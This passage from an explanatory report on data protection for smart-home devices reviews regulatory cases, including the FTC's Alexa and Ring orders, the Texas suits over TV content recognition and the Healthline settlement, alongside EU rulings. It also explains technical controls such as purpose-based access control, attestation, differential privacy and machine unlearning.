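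Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. It had to delete inactive child profiles and certain recordings and location data, and it may not use data covered by a deletion request to create or improve a data product. This last condition restricts a secondary use even if users consent to it through a pop-up.

The FTC announced the Ring case on the same day. It alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors, including a contractor's staff in Ukraine, watch customers' private videos, and that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of at least 81 women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Until January 2018, Ring also used customers' videos to train algorithms without adequate notice or consent. Its terms mentioned "product improvement and development", the sort of phrase that the Article 29 Working Party considered too vague to specify a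 purpose. The complaint also alleged that poor security had let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers.

Ring disputed the allegations and said it had dealt with the problems years earlier. It agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, introduce a privacy and security programme, and delete videos and face data from before 2018, along with anything it had derived from them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so Ring paid refunds, while Amazon paid a penalty under the children's privacy law.

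### Model deletion orders

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy unlawfully used data and the models or algorithms it built from that data. The FTC used one in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that trained face recognition on its users' pictures.

Regulators order a company to delete the trained model as well as the data because deleting the data alone would leave it with most of the benefit. Suppose a doorbell maker spends a year training a person detector on clips it had no right to use. By the time a regulator acts, the company may no longer need the clips. If it must also delete the detector, it loses the year's work and has to pay to train any replacement lawfully. A company that expects this has a reason to check that it has the right to use its data before training.

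The order also avoids the European argument over whether a model contains personal data, because it depends only on where the model came from. That suits a model like the fall detector in an insurer's hands, because the customers object to what the company made with their video. But the FTC has no general rule against incompatible uses, so it could make such an order only if the company had treated those customers deceptively or unfairly.

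These orders can come too late to have much effect. The Ring order came in 2023 and covered videos from before 2018. A detector trained on 2017 video was probably obsolete by then, unless later versions were built on it, which is difficult to trace. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has deleted every copy or derivative, so regulators rely on sworn statements, records and the threat of penalties. The remedy can also be disproportionate when a small amount of unlawful data has gone into a very large model.

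### Texas and the five television makers

On 15 December 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL. He alleged that they recorded people's viewing without consent and sold the information for targeted advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, reports that the state sought up to $10,000 per violation, and up to $250,000 where the customer was 65 or older. It adds that Samsung's customers allegedly needed up to 200 clicks to reach the relevant disclosures.

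The first rulings were split. On 17 December a court in Comal County temporarily barred Hisense from collecting data through ACR, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two days later, judges in two other counties refused similar orders against LG and TCL, Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton’s Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025) reported. Texas then dropped its case against LG and refiled it in a different county on 29 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Again Faces Paxton Data Recording Case Following Texas Refile* (2025).

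Judge Benjamin Smith granted the Samsung order by mistake on 5 January 2026, before discovering that the matter already had a hearing date, a member of his staff explained in Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Judge Granted Paxton TV Spying Victory by Mistake* (2026). He vacated it the next day. On 9 January, after the hearing, he refused the state's request, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Samsung Defeats Texas’ Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026). Some accounts of the litigation still mention the order without noting that he vacated it, but it is not evidence that a court found Samsung's practices unlawful.

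Samsung settled on 26 February, and the judge signed the Collin County District Court's *Agreed Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) the following day. The judgment bars Samsung from collecting or using viewing data from customers in Texas without "affirmative express consent". Samsung must first disclose what data it will collect, its purposes, and a simple way to withdraw consent. It must ask again if it materially changes the terms. On 2026 and later models, the request must appear on its own screen, separate from the privacy notice and the terms of service.

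The disclosure of purposes and the duty to ask again make this a fair imitation of purpose limitation, produced by a lawsuit about deception. It binds Samsung for only five years, though, and several provisions are weaker than the headline:

- Once a customer agrees, nothing in the judgment limits the use of viewing data for advertising.
- "Viewing data" means data collected from 180 days after the judgment, which falls in late August 2026. Samsung need not delete anything it gathered before then.
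- The suggested summary for the consent screen says that the service "uses Automatic Content Recognition technology to identify and analyze content on your device". It doesn't mention advertisements, although the definition of consent requires Samsung to disclose its purposes somewhere.
- Samsung pays nothing and admits nothing, and its customers can't sue to enforce the terms.

Samsung said that its earlier policy already complied with Texas rules and that its televisions "do not spy on consumers", CyberInsider reported. Paxton praised Samsung for being among the first television companies to make the changes.

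LG followed on 11 May 2026. It agreed not to use ACR without informed consent, to display a disclosure on its sets and website, and to offer an opt-out, according to Casady (2026), in *Litigation Roundup*. The injunction again lasts five years, with no admission of liability, and prohibits any transfer of viewing data to the Chinese Communist Party. The National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) calls the upfront opt-out the main change, but an opt-out allows collection until the viewer objects, whereas consent must come before collection starts. Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026) reported that LG must obtain consent when it makes the disclosure or immediately afterwards, so the opt-out is best understood as the way to withdraw that consent.

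The settlements protect only Texans. Secure Privacy expects both companies to use the new screens nationwide, because maintaining a separate version for one state would be wasteful. They may do so, but they don't technically have to. Aaron Alva, a former FTC technologist, told IAPP that a maker can identify sets in Texas by their internet addresses and switch off collection remotely. A company that earns money from viewing data in the other 49 states has a motive to limit the changes to Texas.

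The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still running in July 2026, InternetUA reported, with no publicly reported move towards settlement by Sony or TCL. The December order against Hisense is probably no longer in force, although Secure Privacy describes it as such. These orders in Texas normally lapse after 14 days, with one extension, unless the company agrees to more. The state's position may change, because Paxton is leaving office and has been dropping lawsuits. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that his successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of them. The three remaining cases could therefore end without any court deciding whether ACR by default deceives people.

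Private lawsuits have not yet filled the gap in enforcement. Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection* reported that a federal judge in California dismissed most of a proposed class action over Sony's sale of viewing data, including more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims, but let two common-law claims proceed. Five owners of Samsung televisions filed a similar action in 2026.

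### California enforces a purpose rule

The privacy statutes of Texas and California both contain a purpose rule. Texas sued the television makers under its deceptive-practices law instead, but California has enforced its purpose rule directly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, first enforced it in a settlement on 1 July 2025 with Healthline, a health information website. Healthline paid $1.55 million, at the time the largest settlement under California's statute.

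Healthline had passed the titles of articles people read to advertising companies, along with identifiers. Some titles, such as one addressed to people newly diagnosed with HIV, suggested that the reader had a diagnosis. The state alleged that this breached purpose limitation because readers would not reasonably expect a health site to share such information for advertising. It also alleged that the site's opt-out had not worked and that its contracts with advertising companies lacked the required protections. Healthline denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop sharing titles that reveal a diagnosis, even with readers' consent.

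If a television reports that someone watched a week of films about living with dementia, it gives an advertiser roughly the same hint about that person's health as Healthline's article web addresses did. California has not yet used this argument against a television maker, and a maker would reply that its set-up screens mention advertising, which affects what customers expect under the state's regulations. Healthline had also published a privacy policy, but the state still thought that sharing a probable diagnosis went beyond what readers expected.

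### The Court of Justice on Meta's advertising

The Court of Justice's two main judgments on advertising together restrict what a speaker or television company can do in Europe, although neither concerns a household device.

The first, case C-252/21, began in 2019, when Germany's competition authority prohibited Facebook from combining data from its own service with users' data from other websites and apps without their consent. On 4 July 2023 the court ruled on Meta's legal bases for the processing. A company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service the customer signed up for. The court doubted that personalised content met this test, because Meta could offer the network without it. It also found that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising. Users of a free service can't reasonably expect it to process their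 data for advertising without consent, so their rights override the company's interest in financing itself that way.

That leaves consent, to which the court attached conditions. A dominant company can obtain valid consent, but its dominance weighs against finding that consent valid. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service doesn't need without losing the service altogether. The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A television can show a film without reporting it to the maker, so a buyer who refuses ACR ought to keep a working television.

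Meta responded to the court's words about a fee by offering Europeans, from November 2023, a choice between accepting personalised advertisements and paying a monthly subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million under a separate law on dominant platforms, because the choice did not include an equivalent service that used less personal data. The court's wording suggests that a speaker maker could also sometimes lawfully charge more for a speaker without advertising profiles than for one with them. For the fee to be "appropriate", refusing the profiles must remain a realistic option, because otherwise consent is not free.

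Case C-446/21, decided on 4 October 2024, set the data minimisation limit on pooling data for advertising. Maximilian Schrems, who founded noyb, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Austrian court asked, partly as a matter of purpose limitation, whether that allowed Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. The Court of Justice said no, relying instead on the rules on sensitive data. A person who makes one fact public does not release everything else a company can collect on the same subject. A resident who tells a smart speaker about an illness has made even less public than Schrems did.

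In both judgments, the court relied on legal basis and minimisation instead of the compatibility test, but reached similar results. This suggests that a European regulator who objected to household profiling could choose between several rules. It would be sensible to choose the rule whose breach is easiest to prove, which helps to explain why courts have decided so few cases on purpose limitation.

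### The Data Act and data from connected products

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives people who own or rent connected products a right to the data those products generate. A household can ask the maker of its heating system to send the readings to another company, such as an energy adviser. The law aims to enable reuse, so its drafters had to prevent it from being used to get around purpose limitation.

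Article 6 therefore allows the receiving company to process the data only for the purposes and under the conditions agreed with the user, and requires it to erase the data when it no longer needs them for the agreed purpose. The company may not use the data for profiling unless that is necessary to provide the service the user requested. So the energy adviser may work out when the house is usually empty to set a heating schedule the user wants, but may not use the same inference to sell customer segments to burglar-alarm companies. The company also may not pressure or manipulate users through its interface design. Large platforms the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", including Amazon and Google, can't receive data under this right.

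The profiling ban is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because a user's consent doesn't permit profiling that the service doesn't need. But the ban applies to companies that receive the data at the user's request, not to the maker that already has them. The maker must still follow the GDPR when it uses personal data. To use non-personal data, it needs a contract with the user, which a buyer will often accept during set-up. A small energy adviser therefore faces a specific ban, while a thermostat company that has collected ten years of readings has to follow only the general rules.

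The Act also excludes content, including the most revealing household recordings. It covers data about how a camera or television operates, but not the footage the camera records or the film the television plays.

### Britain's guidance and the protection of children

Britain's regulator, the ICO, published its final guidance on connected consumer products in June 2026, a year after consulting on a draft. The guidance explains how the ICO interprets existing law. It creates no new offences, but it makes it harder for a manufacturer to plead uncertainty later. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also raised the maximum fine for breaching the British version of the device rule, best known for cookie banners, from £500,000 to the GDPR level of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

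The ICO is also reviewing televisions, and earlier research suggests it could start with the settings for refusing tracking. Anselmi and colleagues had to change eleven of them on an LG set. The UK GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. If a viewer can accept everything with one button at set-up, requiring eleven changes to turn tracking off is difficult to defend.

European and American authorities agree most about children's data. In 2026 the data protection authorities of the G7 countries issued a joint paper on the subject. The group can't fine anyone, but its members, including the ICO and the FTC, can. The FTC has also tightened its children's privacy rule. Since April 2026, covered companies have needed separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In adopting the change, the FTC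 said that disclosure for advertising or to train AI is not integral. This is close to a purpose limitation rule, but it applies only to online services that are aimed at children or whose operators know a user is under 13.

### Does a consent screen change anything?

Critics complain that many of these cases end with a new notice or consent screen and let the secondary use continue. The table compares how each settlement dealt with the data the company already had and what it allowed the company to do afterwards.

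| Case | Payment | Data already collected | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vizio, 2017 | $2.2 million | Delete viewing data from before March 2016 | Advertising allowed with consent |
| Alexa, 2023 | $25 million | Delete some children's recordings and location data | No product improvement with data that customers asked to delete |
| Ring, 2023 | $5.8 million | Delete pre-2018 videos, face data and models built from them | New privacy programme and limits on human review |
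| Healthline, 2025 | $1.55 million | No deletion announced | No sharing of titles that reveal a diagnosis |
| Samsung, 2026 | None | Not covered | Advertising allowed with consent |
| LG, 2026 | None | No deletion announced | Advertising allowed with consent |

The criticism fits the television cases well. The FTC made Vizio pay and delete data in 2017, and Texas obtained less from Samsung in 2026. The Vizio order did little to change the industry because it bound only Vizio. By 2025 Texas was accusing five other makers of much the same conduct.

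A consent screen has other limits in a home. One person answers, usually while impatient to watch something, and that answer covers everyone who watches later. The company that designs the screen also profits when people agree. Folks told IAPP that manufacturers have bundled consent into device set-up since the early days of connected products, sometimes together with features people need to use the television.

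A refusal also protects viewers only if the opt-out setting works. Anselmi and colleagues found in 2024 that opting out stopped the automatic content recognition (ACR) traffic on the sets they tested. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* describes a newer American study, which found that opting out doesn't work on some platforms. In Portugal, the consumer association Citizens Voice has asked the courts to investigate LG's handling of viewers' data, and LG denies the allegations behind the case. If an opt-out setting doesn't work, the company's statement about it is false, which is the kind of violation American regulators are best equipped to punish.

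The argument for consent screens is that people say they want them. In the American survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, the owner's consent raised the acceptability of a data flow more than any other condition, and both sets of British jurors asked for an opt-in. A regulator that banned advertising based on viewing data would also overrule people who understand the trade-off and prefer cheaper televisions.

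The stronger defence is that asking people fairly changes the outcome, because many refuse. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites. The analytics firm Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users agreed, while AppsFlyer, which counted only people who had seen the prompt, put the figure at nearly half. By either estimate, a system that had tracked most people by default could no longer track the majority of them. Both firms sell services to advertisers, and an app prompt differs from a television set-up screen, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

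The design of a consent request matters as much as its presence. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively accept third-party cookies if no boxes were pre-ticked and each purpose required separate consent. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 or 23 percentage points, although only 40 people took part. noyb cites industry figures showing that more than 99% of visitors accept tracking when the alternative is to pay.

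The same people may almost all refuse or almost all accept, depending on how the consent screen is designed. This weakens both the claim that a consent requirement achieves nothing and any company's claim that a high acceptance rate proves its customers are content. Regulators can make a consent requirement much more effective by specifying the screen in detail, with equal buttons for yes and no, a separate question about advertising, and no penalty for refusing. The Samsung judgment requires a separate screen and a noticeable disclosure, but not a refuse button of equal size or a separate choice for each purpose.

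Consent also can't replace limits that apply even when the customer agrees to a use. Examples include the ban on Amazon using deleted data to improve its products, the ban on Healthline sharing diagnostic article titles, and the Data Act's limit on profiling. These limits also protect guests and children who never see the consent screen. But they require a regulator to decide that a particular use is wrong, which is harder to defend in court than a demand for clearer notice, and companies are less willing to accept them in a settlement.

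Texas could soon provide better evidence than cookie studies. Samsung's new consent rule took effect there in late August 2026, so the company can now count how many households agree to ACR on the new screen and compare that with states where nothing has changed. The judgment doesn't require Samsung to publish the figure or give it to the attorney general.

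## Technical ways to hold data to a purpose

A regulator checking whether a company obeys an order relies mostly on the company's own records and sworn statements. To reduce this reliance on trust, engineers have built devices that analyse sound without sending it anywhere, databases that block requests made for a purpose that isn't permitted, and servers that can prove which program they are running. Other methods limit what a trained model can reveal about one household, or try to detect and reverse misuse afterwards.

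Nearly all of these methods enforce a purpose the company chose and wrote into its own systems. They work well against accidents and dishonest employees, but much less well when the company's management decides to use the data differently.

### Keeping the data at home

On-device processing means analysing sensor data inside the product so that the raw data does not have to leave the home. The wake-word detector in a smart speaker is the most familiar example. A robot vacuum could likewise record a cable's position on its map and delete the photograph of the cable.

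Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the advantages of processing data on users' Apple phones and computers. Users control the hardware, researchers can inspect it, and Apple keeps no special access. Because the data are spread across millions of devices, an attacker also has no single place to break into. A camera maker that prevents inspection of its software offers fewer of these advantages.

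On-device processing limits where raw data go, but not what they are used for. A television with automatic content recognition (ACR) fingerprints the picture on the set without sending the picture itself to the maker, but the maker still learns what the household watched. The protection depends on how much the uploaded result reveals.

The owner also has to trust the maker's future software, since a remote update can add a function like ACR to a television already in the home, as Vizio's update did. Outsiders may notice only that the device has started to send more data.

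A local hub, a small computer in the home that controls devices from several makers and stores their history, goes further. It lets the lights and heating work without the makers' servers. The Open Home Foundation is the non-profit organisation behind Home Assistant, a widely used program for such hubs. Its *Privacy in the smart home* (2025) calls for every device to have a documented local interface that gives access to all its functions wherever feasible. It also says that any function that sends data out of the home should stay off until the owner turns it on, and that the owner should be able to turn off each one separately. A maker could still offer an app for switching on the lights from abroad, for example, but would have to explain which data the app needs and why.

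The hub makes purpose limitation almost unnecessary for data the maker never receives, such as a heating schedule, because the maker cannot reuse it. Some products, however, work only through the maker's cloud and still send data there when connected to a hub. Devices on a home network can also find and query one another. The foundation gives the example of a baby monitor whose owner has denied it internet access. Another company's device on the same network may still be able to discover the monitor and reach its pictures or stored files, and that device may have an internet connection.

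Keeping sensor data on a home hub gives the hub's owner a searchable record of when everyone in the house came home, slept and turned on the lights. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so a controlling partner who consults that record is largely outside its rule on purposes. A hub is much better than the cloud for someone worried about the speaker's maker, but it may be worse for a lodger or a domestic worker, because the law at least applies to the cloud.

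### Databases that ask for a reason

Many household products will continue to send data to a company, and the next group of methods governs what happens to it there. Ordinary access control determines which employees may open which files. Byun and Li point out in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* that privacy promises are usually about purposes instead. For example, a company promises to use an address for deliveries and billing without saying which staff may read it.

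In their design, each piece of data carries its intended purposes, and each request for data comes with an access purpose. The database releases the data only if the two agree. Purposes form a tree, with general ones above specific ones. A speaker maker might use this one:

- **Service:** answering requests; fixing faults
- **Marketing:** advertising its own products; advertising other companies' products

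The company can allow some purposes and prohibit others. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also blocks everything above and below it, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. Byun and Li write the permitted purposes as AIP↓ − PIP↕, where AIP is the set of allowed purposes, PIP is the set of prohibited ones, ↓ adds the purposes below, and ↕ adds those above and below.

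Suppose the company allows its data to be used for service and marketing, but not for advertising other companies' products. An employee may then retrieve the data to fix faults or to advertise the company's own speakers. A request labelled only "marketing" fails, because marketing could include advertising other companies' products. This rule stops staff from getting round a specific prohibition by naming a broader purpose.

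The labels can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry. A company could therefore allow one customer's shopping list to be used for marketing but not another's, or give children's recordings stricter labels than adults'.

The database must determine the purpose of each request for data. Byun and Li considered having it infer the purpose from the context of the request, but thought this would be hard to do both accurately and efficiently. They chose to have employees state the purpose in each query, for example by adding "FOR marketing". The database then checks that the employee's role permits that purpose. The check can include conditions. For example, a member of the email team may be allowed to retrieve addresses for service updates only during working hours, and only if sending updates is part of that person's job.

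This stops an honest employee from using data for the wrong purpose by mistake, and it leaves a record of the stated reason. It does little to stop an engineer with permission to fix faults from retrieving a customer list for that purpose and then giving it to the sales team. Byun and Li do not address where data go after a query, and they assume that the company has already adopted privacy policies that comply with the law. Customers therefore have to trust the people who write the policies, the administrators who assign the roles, and everyone whose role lets them state a sensitive purpose.

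### Labels that follow the data

Data rarely stay in the table where a company first put them. Engineers copy them, combine them with other tables and train models on the result, and a limit on the original table does not carry over to the copies. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, built a system called Policy Zones to address this problem.

Meta (2024) explains its Policy Zones system with banana data, which engineers may use for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. An engineer labels the source of the data, and a set of rules lists the allowed purposes for that label. When a program reads the data and tries to write them somewhere else, Policy Zones blocks the transfer unless the new use is permitted and the destination carries the same label.

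The company had previously relied on checks in each program and lists of who could open each dataset. This approach required a separate dataset for every purpose and constant code audits, and it became unworkable when a single restriction covered dozens of systems.

Meta (2025) illustrates the method with data about messages, such as delivery times. The program that records these data labels them MESSAGING_DATA. An engineer then writes a query that counts how many messages each user sends per day. Before the query runs, software identifies the tables it will read and write. If the output table lacks the label, the engineer gets an error and suggested fixes. A permitted query receives a signed token, which the storage system checks before it releases the data. The basic rule is that derived data must be restricted at least as tightly as their source.

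The labels also pass from training data to the job that reads it and to the AI model the job produces. Each model has a declared type, such as a spam filter for messages, that identifies its business purpose. This is close to the proposal by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier that a model should remain bound by the purpose of its training data, but Meta applies the rule to itself and can change it.

Meta reports that the system controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. No team of auditors could review that by hand, which is probably the best argument for the approach. It also has several weak points:

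- Some code is too complicated for the software to analyse. Meta still separates the data physically in those cases.
- When engineers introduce a new restriction, the system can at first run in a logging mode, which records violations without blocking them.
- Engineers who write training jobs can override the labels that the system has inferred.
- Engineers can stop a label from spreading, which Meta calls reclassification. Without this, a label would attach itself to every table that had ever touched the data.

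Reclassification is unavoidable and is the most delicate part. Separate safeguards govern it, and permitted methods include review by human experts and certain statistical transformations of the data. If an expert decides that a derived table is no longer sensitive, the table can be used for other purposes.

These controls protect customers mainly against mistakes and employees acting alone. Meta controls the central configuration that lists the allowed purposes, and outsiders can't see the list or the reclassifications. The evidence that the system works also comes from Meta, though one of its engineers is frank about the difficulties in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones: What We Tried That Didn't Work* (Marsala, 2025). For a regulator, the most useful part of such a system may be its change history, because a dated record of who added "advertising" to the allowed purposes for doorbell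 clips would be much better evidence of a new purpose than a privacy notice.

### Servers that prove what they are running

A customer can't inspect a company's data centre, and an AI model generally has to read a request unencrypted to answer it. Some companies have therefore adopted secure hardware with remote attestation. As the server's software loads, a chip calculates a short code that would change if anyone altered the program, then signs the code with a secret key. In the strictest designs, the customer's device sends the request only if the signature is valid and the code matches a program on an approved list.

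Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Purpose limitation is a software requirement of the system, whose servers must use personal data "exclusively for the purpose of fulfilling the user's request" and delete it after replying. Apple left out general-purpose logging and the remote-access tools that data centre administrators normally use, so that staff could not copy data even during an emergency. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who compromised one server should be unable to pick out a particular person's requests.

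Apple also publishes its server software for outside inspection and records a cryptographic measurement of each version in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Its devices refuse to send data to a server whose measurement is not in the log. Researchers can therefore look for code that keeps or diverts requests and be assured that the servers run the code they inspected.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla 2026), with chips from NVIDIA and Intel. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software, and attestation for components that could leak data if compromised relies on at least two independent suppliers. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview. If it has succeeded, a customer can send a request to machines owned by an advertising company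 without relying on that company's promises about advertising.

Google launched a comparable system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* promises that the data are "not accessible to anyone else, not even Google". Google hired the consultancy NCC Group to review the design, which took 100 working days. But the resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), judged that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing the data unless "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

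A central Google service called Borg Prime checks each server and certifies it to the others. A rogue administrator could not subvert the checks alone, but Google could make Borg Prime certify a modified server that also copied requests elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips could always add a hidden way to get data out. The mathematical alternatives are to compute on encrypted data or to split the work among several companies so that none of them sees the whole request. These techniques are practical for simple tasks, but AI models need millions to billions of times more computation.

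Google was less open than Apple at first. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger of codes calculated from the server programs, with outside inspection of the attestation planned for later. An outsider could tell from these codes that a program had changed, but not what the change did.

Implementation errors can undermine a sound design. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a review of Meta's equivalent system for WhatsApp by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was that attestation did not guarantee freshness, a type of flaw that can let a server pass off an old proof as current. At Google, Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of traffic through the relay might reveal a user's identity under particular conditions, though they considered this hard to exploit.

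Even so, attestation is clearly better than a promise in a contract. Business customers of AI services can often buy "zero data retention", a contractual promise that the provider will not keep their requests. Kang (2026) argues in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the software does what the contract requires. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some of which affected requests marked as zero retention. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, then withdrew the zero-retention status of 125 services.

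Attestation proves which program is running, but it does not stop the company from writing a different one. Google's 2025 description of Private AI Compute listed "Ephemeral by design" among its protections, meaning that the system discards a user's data when the session ends. In September 2026, Google announced a persistent memory for the same system in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reported the plan as a way to give assistants continuity between devices. Many users will welcome an assistant that remembers them, and Google may protect the memory as carefully as it protected the session. But even though attestation worked as intended, someone who trusted the system because it forgot everything now has to assess a different system.

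### Limiting what a model learns about one household

To improve a product, a company can use federated learning to train a model without collecting the recordings in one place. The server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains it a little on its own data and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes from thousands of homes, updates the model and starts another round.

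In federated learning, the recordings stay at home, but the model changes that each device sends out can still reveal them. Researchers have rebuilt recognisable training pictures from a single device's changes. With secure aggregation, devices add random numbers that cancel out in the total, so the server learns the sum but no individual contribution. Customers still have to trust the software that does the masking and the company that decides what to train. Federated learning does not restrict what the devices train models to do. A device that fine-tunes a speech recogniser overnight could also train a model to detect depression in a voice, and its owner would see no difference. In the EU, federated learning would probably still need consent under the rule on reading information from a device, unless the training were strictly necessary for the service.

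Differential privacy puts a number on what a result can reveal. It requires a training procedure to produce nearly the same results whether or not any one household took part. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies the definition if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one household's data, and for every set S of possible results. The left side is the probability of getting a result in S from one dataset, and the right side limits how much it can exceed the probability from the other. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two must be. δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that break the limit.

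Before examining a finished model, an observer might think there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the company trained it on a particular family's recordings. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can raise or lower those odds by more than a factor of e, about 2.72. The odds can therefore rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23%, or fall to a probability of about 4%. These limits hold however skilled the observer is and whatever else they know.

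The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The table starts from the same 10% suspicion, again with δ = 0.

| ε | Highest probability the observer can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 8 | 99.7% |

A company that advertises differential privacy tells its customers very little unless it also states ε and what the guarantee covers. If the guarantee protects a single recording with ε = 0.1, a household that contributes 100 recordings may have protection of only ε = 10. At that level, an attacker who starts with even odds that the household's data was used could become more than 99.9% sure. Repeated training on the same data weakens the protection in a similar way. The second parameter, δ, must be far smaller than one divided by the number of households, because a procedure that published the entire file of one household chosen at random from a million would satisfy the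 definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million.

With a simple survey, a company can learn about its customers as a group while learning little about any one of them. Suppose each device answers the question "is this household expecting a baby?" truthfully 73% of the time and falsely 27%. The ratio between the two is e, so ε = 1. If 2% of 100,000 households are expecting, about 27,800 devices will answer yes. Because the company knows how often answers are false, it can calculate from this total that about 2% of households are expecting, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. But a "yes" from one household raises the company's estimate of the chance that it is expecting only from 2% to about 5%.

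To train a model in this way, a company usually limits each household's influence on each update and then adds random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, and tends to reduce it most for groups with few examples, including the speakers with unusual accents whose data developers most want.

Differential privacy limits how much a result reveals about any one person in the data, but it does not restrict how anyone uses the result. A company could use a differentially private survey estimate to plan a maternity service or to sell advertising to pram makers. An insurer could use a fall detector trained with ε = 1 to score applicants for frailty, and the people whose videos trained it to measure an unsteady walk could not object that it revealed anything about them.

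Differential privacy can make reuse easier. Strong protection would help a company show that its model is anonymous under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, in which case purpose limitation would no longer apply to the model. Meta's reclassification rules have a similar effect, since they list differential privacy among the transformations that may allow engineers to drop a label. This is reasonable if the concern is exposure, but it does not help customers who objected to the purpose.

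Google (2025) describes combining these methods to produce statistics about how people use Private AI Compute. Open-source software on secure hardware processes the individual data, and Google receives only anonymous totals, such as totals protected by differential privacy. Outsiders can verify the software, so they don't have to trust Google about how much noise it adds. They would still have to inspect each new calculation to learn what Google wants to know.

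### Checking and undoing

An auditor who suspects that a company trained a model on household recordings can use membership inference, which tests the model for signs that those recordings were in its training data. In 2026 experiments, these tests worked well on two video generators but barely beat guessing on speech, the data that matters most to smart speaker owners.

A good score also doesn't prove that the company trained on a recording, since the model may find it easy because the voice is clear or the sentence is common. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the test would give a false positive, and one way to find out is to plant evidence at random. The auditor writes 1,000 nonsensical shopping lists, picks one by lottery and has it read repeatedly to a smart speaker registered to a test account. The auditor later tests the model on all 1,000 lists. If the company never trained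 on the account's recordings, the chosen list has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring best.

Finding the planted list would prove that the company trained on it, but not that the company lacked permission, which depends on its notices and legal basis. Not finding it wouldn't clear the company, because the model may have trained on the list without memorising it, or the company may have filtered out odd requests. The auditor therefore needs the model's internal scores, which a regulator can demand but a customer can't.

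Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The only sure way is to retrain the model without that data, which may be very expensive. Engineers can reduce the cost by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' outputs. When a household withdraws, the company retrains one model on a twentieth of the data. Because each model is trained on less data, the combined output may be less accurate.

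Most proposals for making large models forget data avoid retraining. They adjust the existing parameters until the model performs badly on that data, while trying to preserve its other abilities. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that, after unlearning of this kind, language models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Storing the parameters with less precision, a routine way of shrinking a model, raised the figure to 83%. Makers of household devices shrink models to fit them onto cheap chips, so the model in a smart speaker could retain more of that knowledge than the version the company tested.

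Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) explains that querying a model cannot prove that it has unlearned data, and that proof is possible only at the level of the implementation. Different datasets can lead to the same parameters, so the finished model does not show which examples it was trained on. A regulator would need to see how the company carried out the unlearning, perhaps through logs or a retraining job on attested hardware. A model deletion order is simpler because the company destroys the whole model, so nobody has to determine what it retains.

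Unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. It suits a customer who wants to withdraw, but it doesn't limit what the model is used for. If a thousand households withdraw from a model that a company has sold to insurers, the model gets slightly worse, but the insurers can still use it for the same purpose.

### One recording through the whole system

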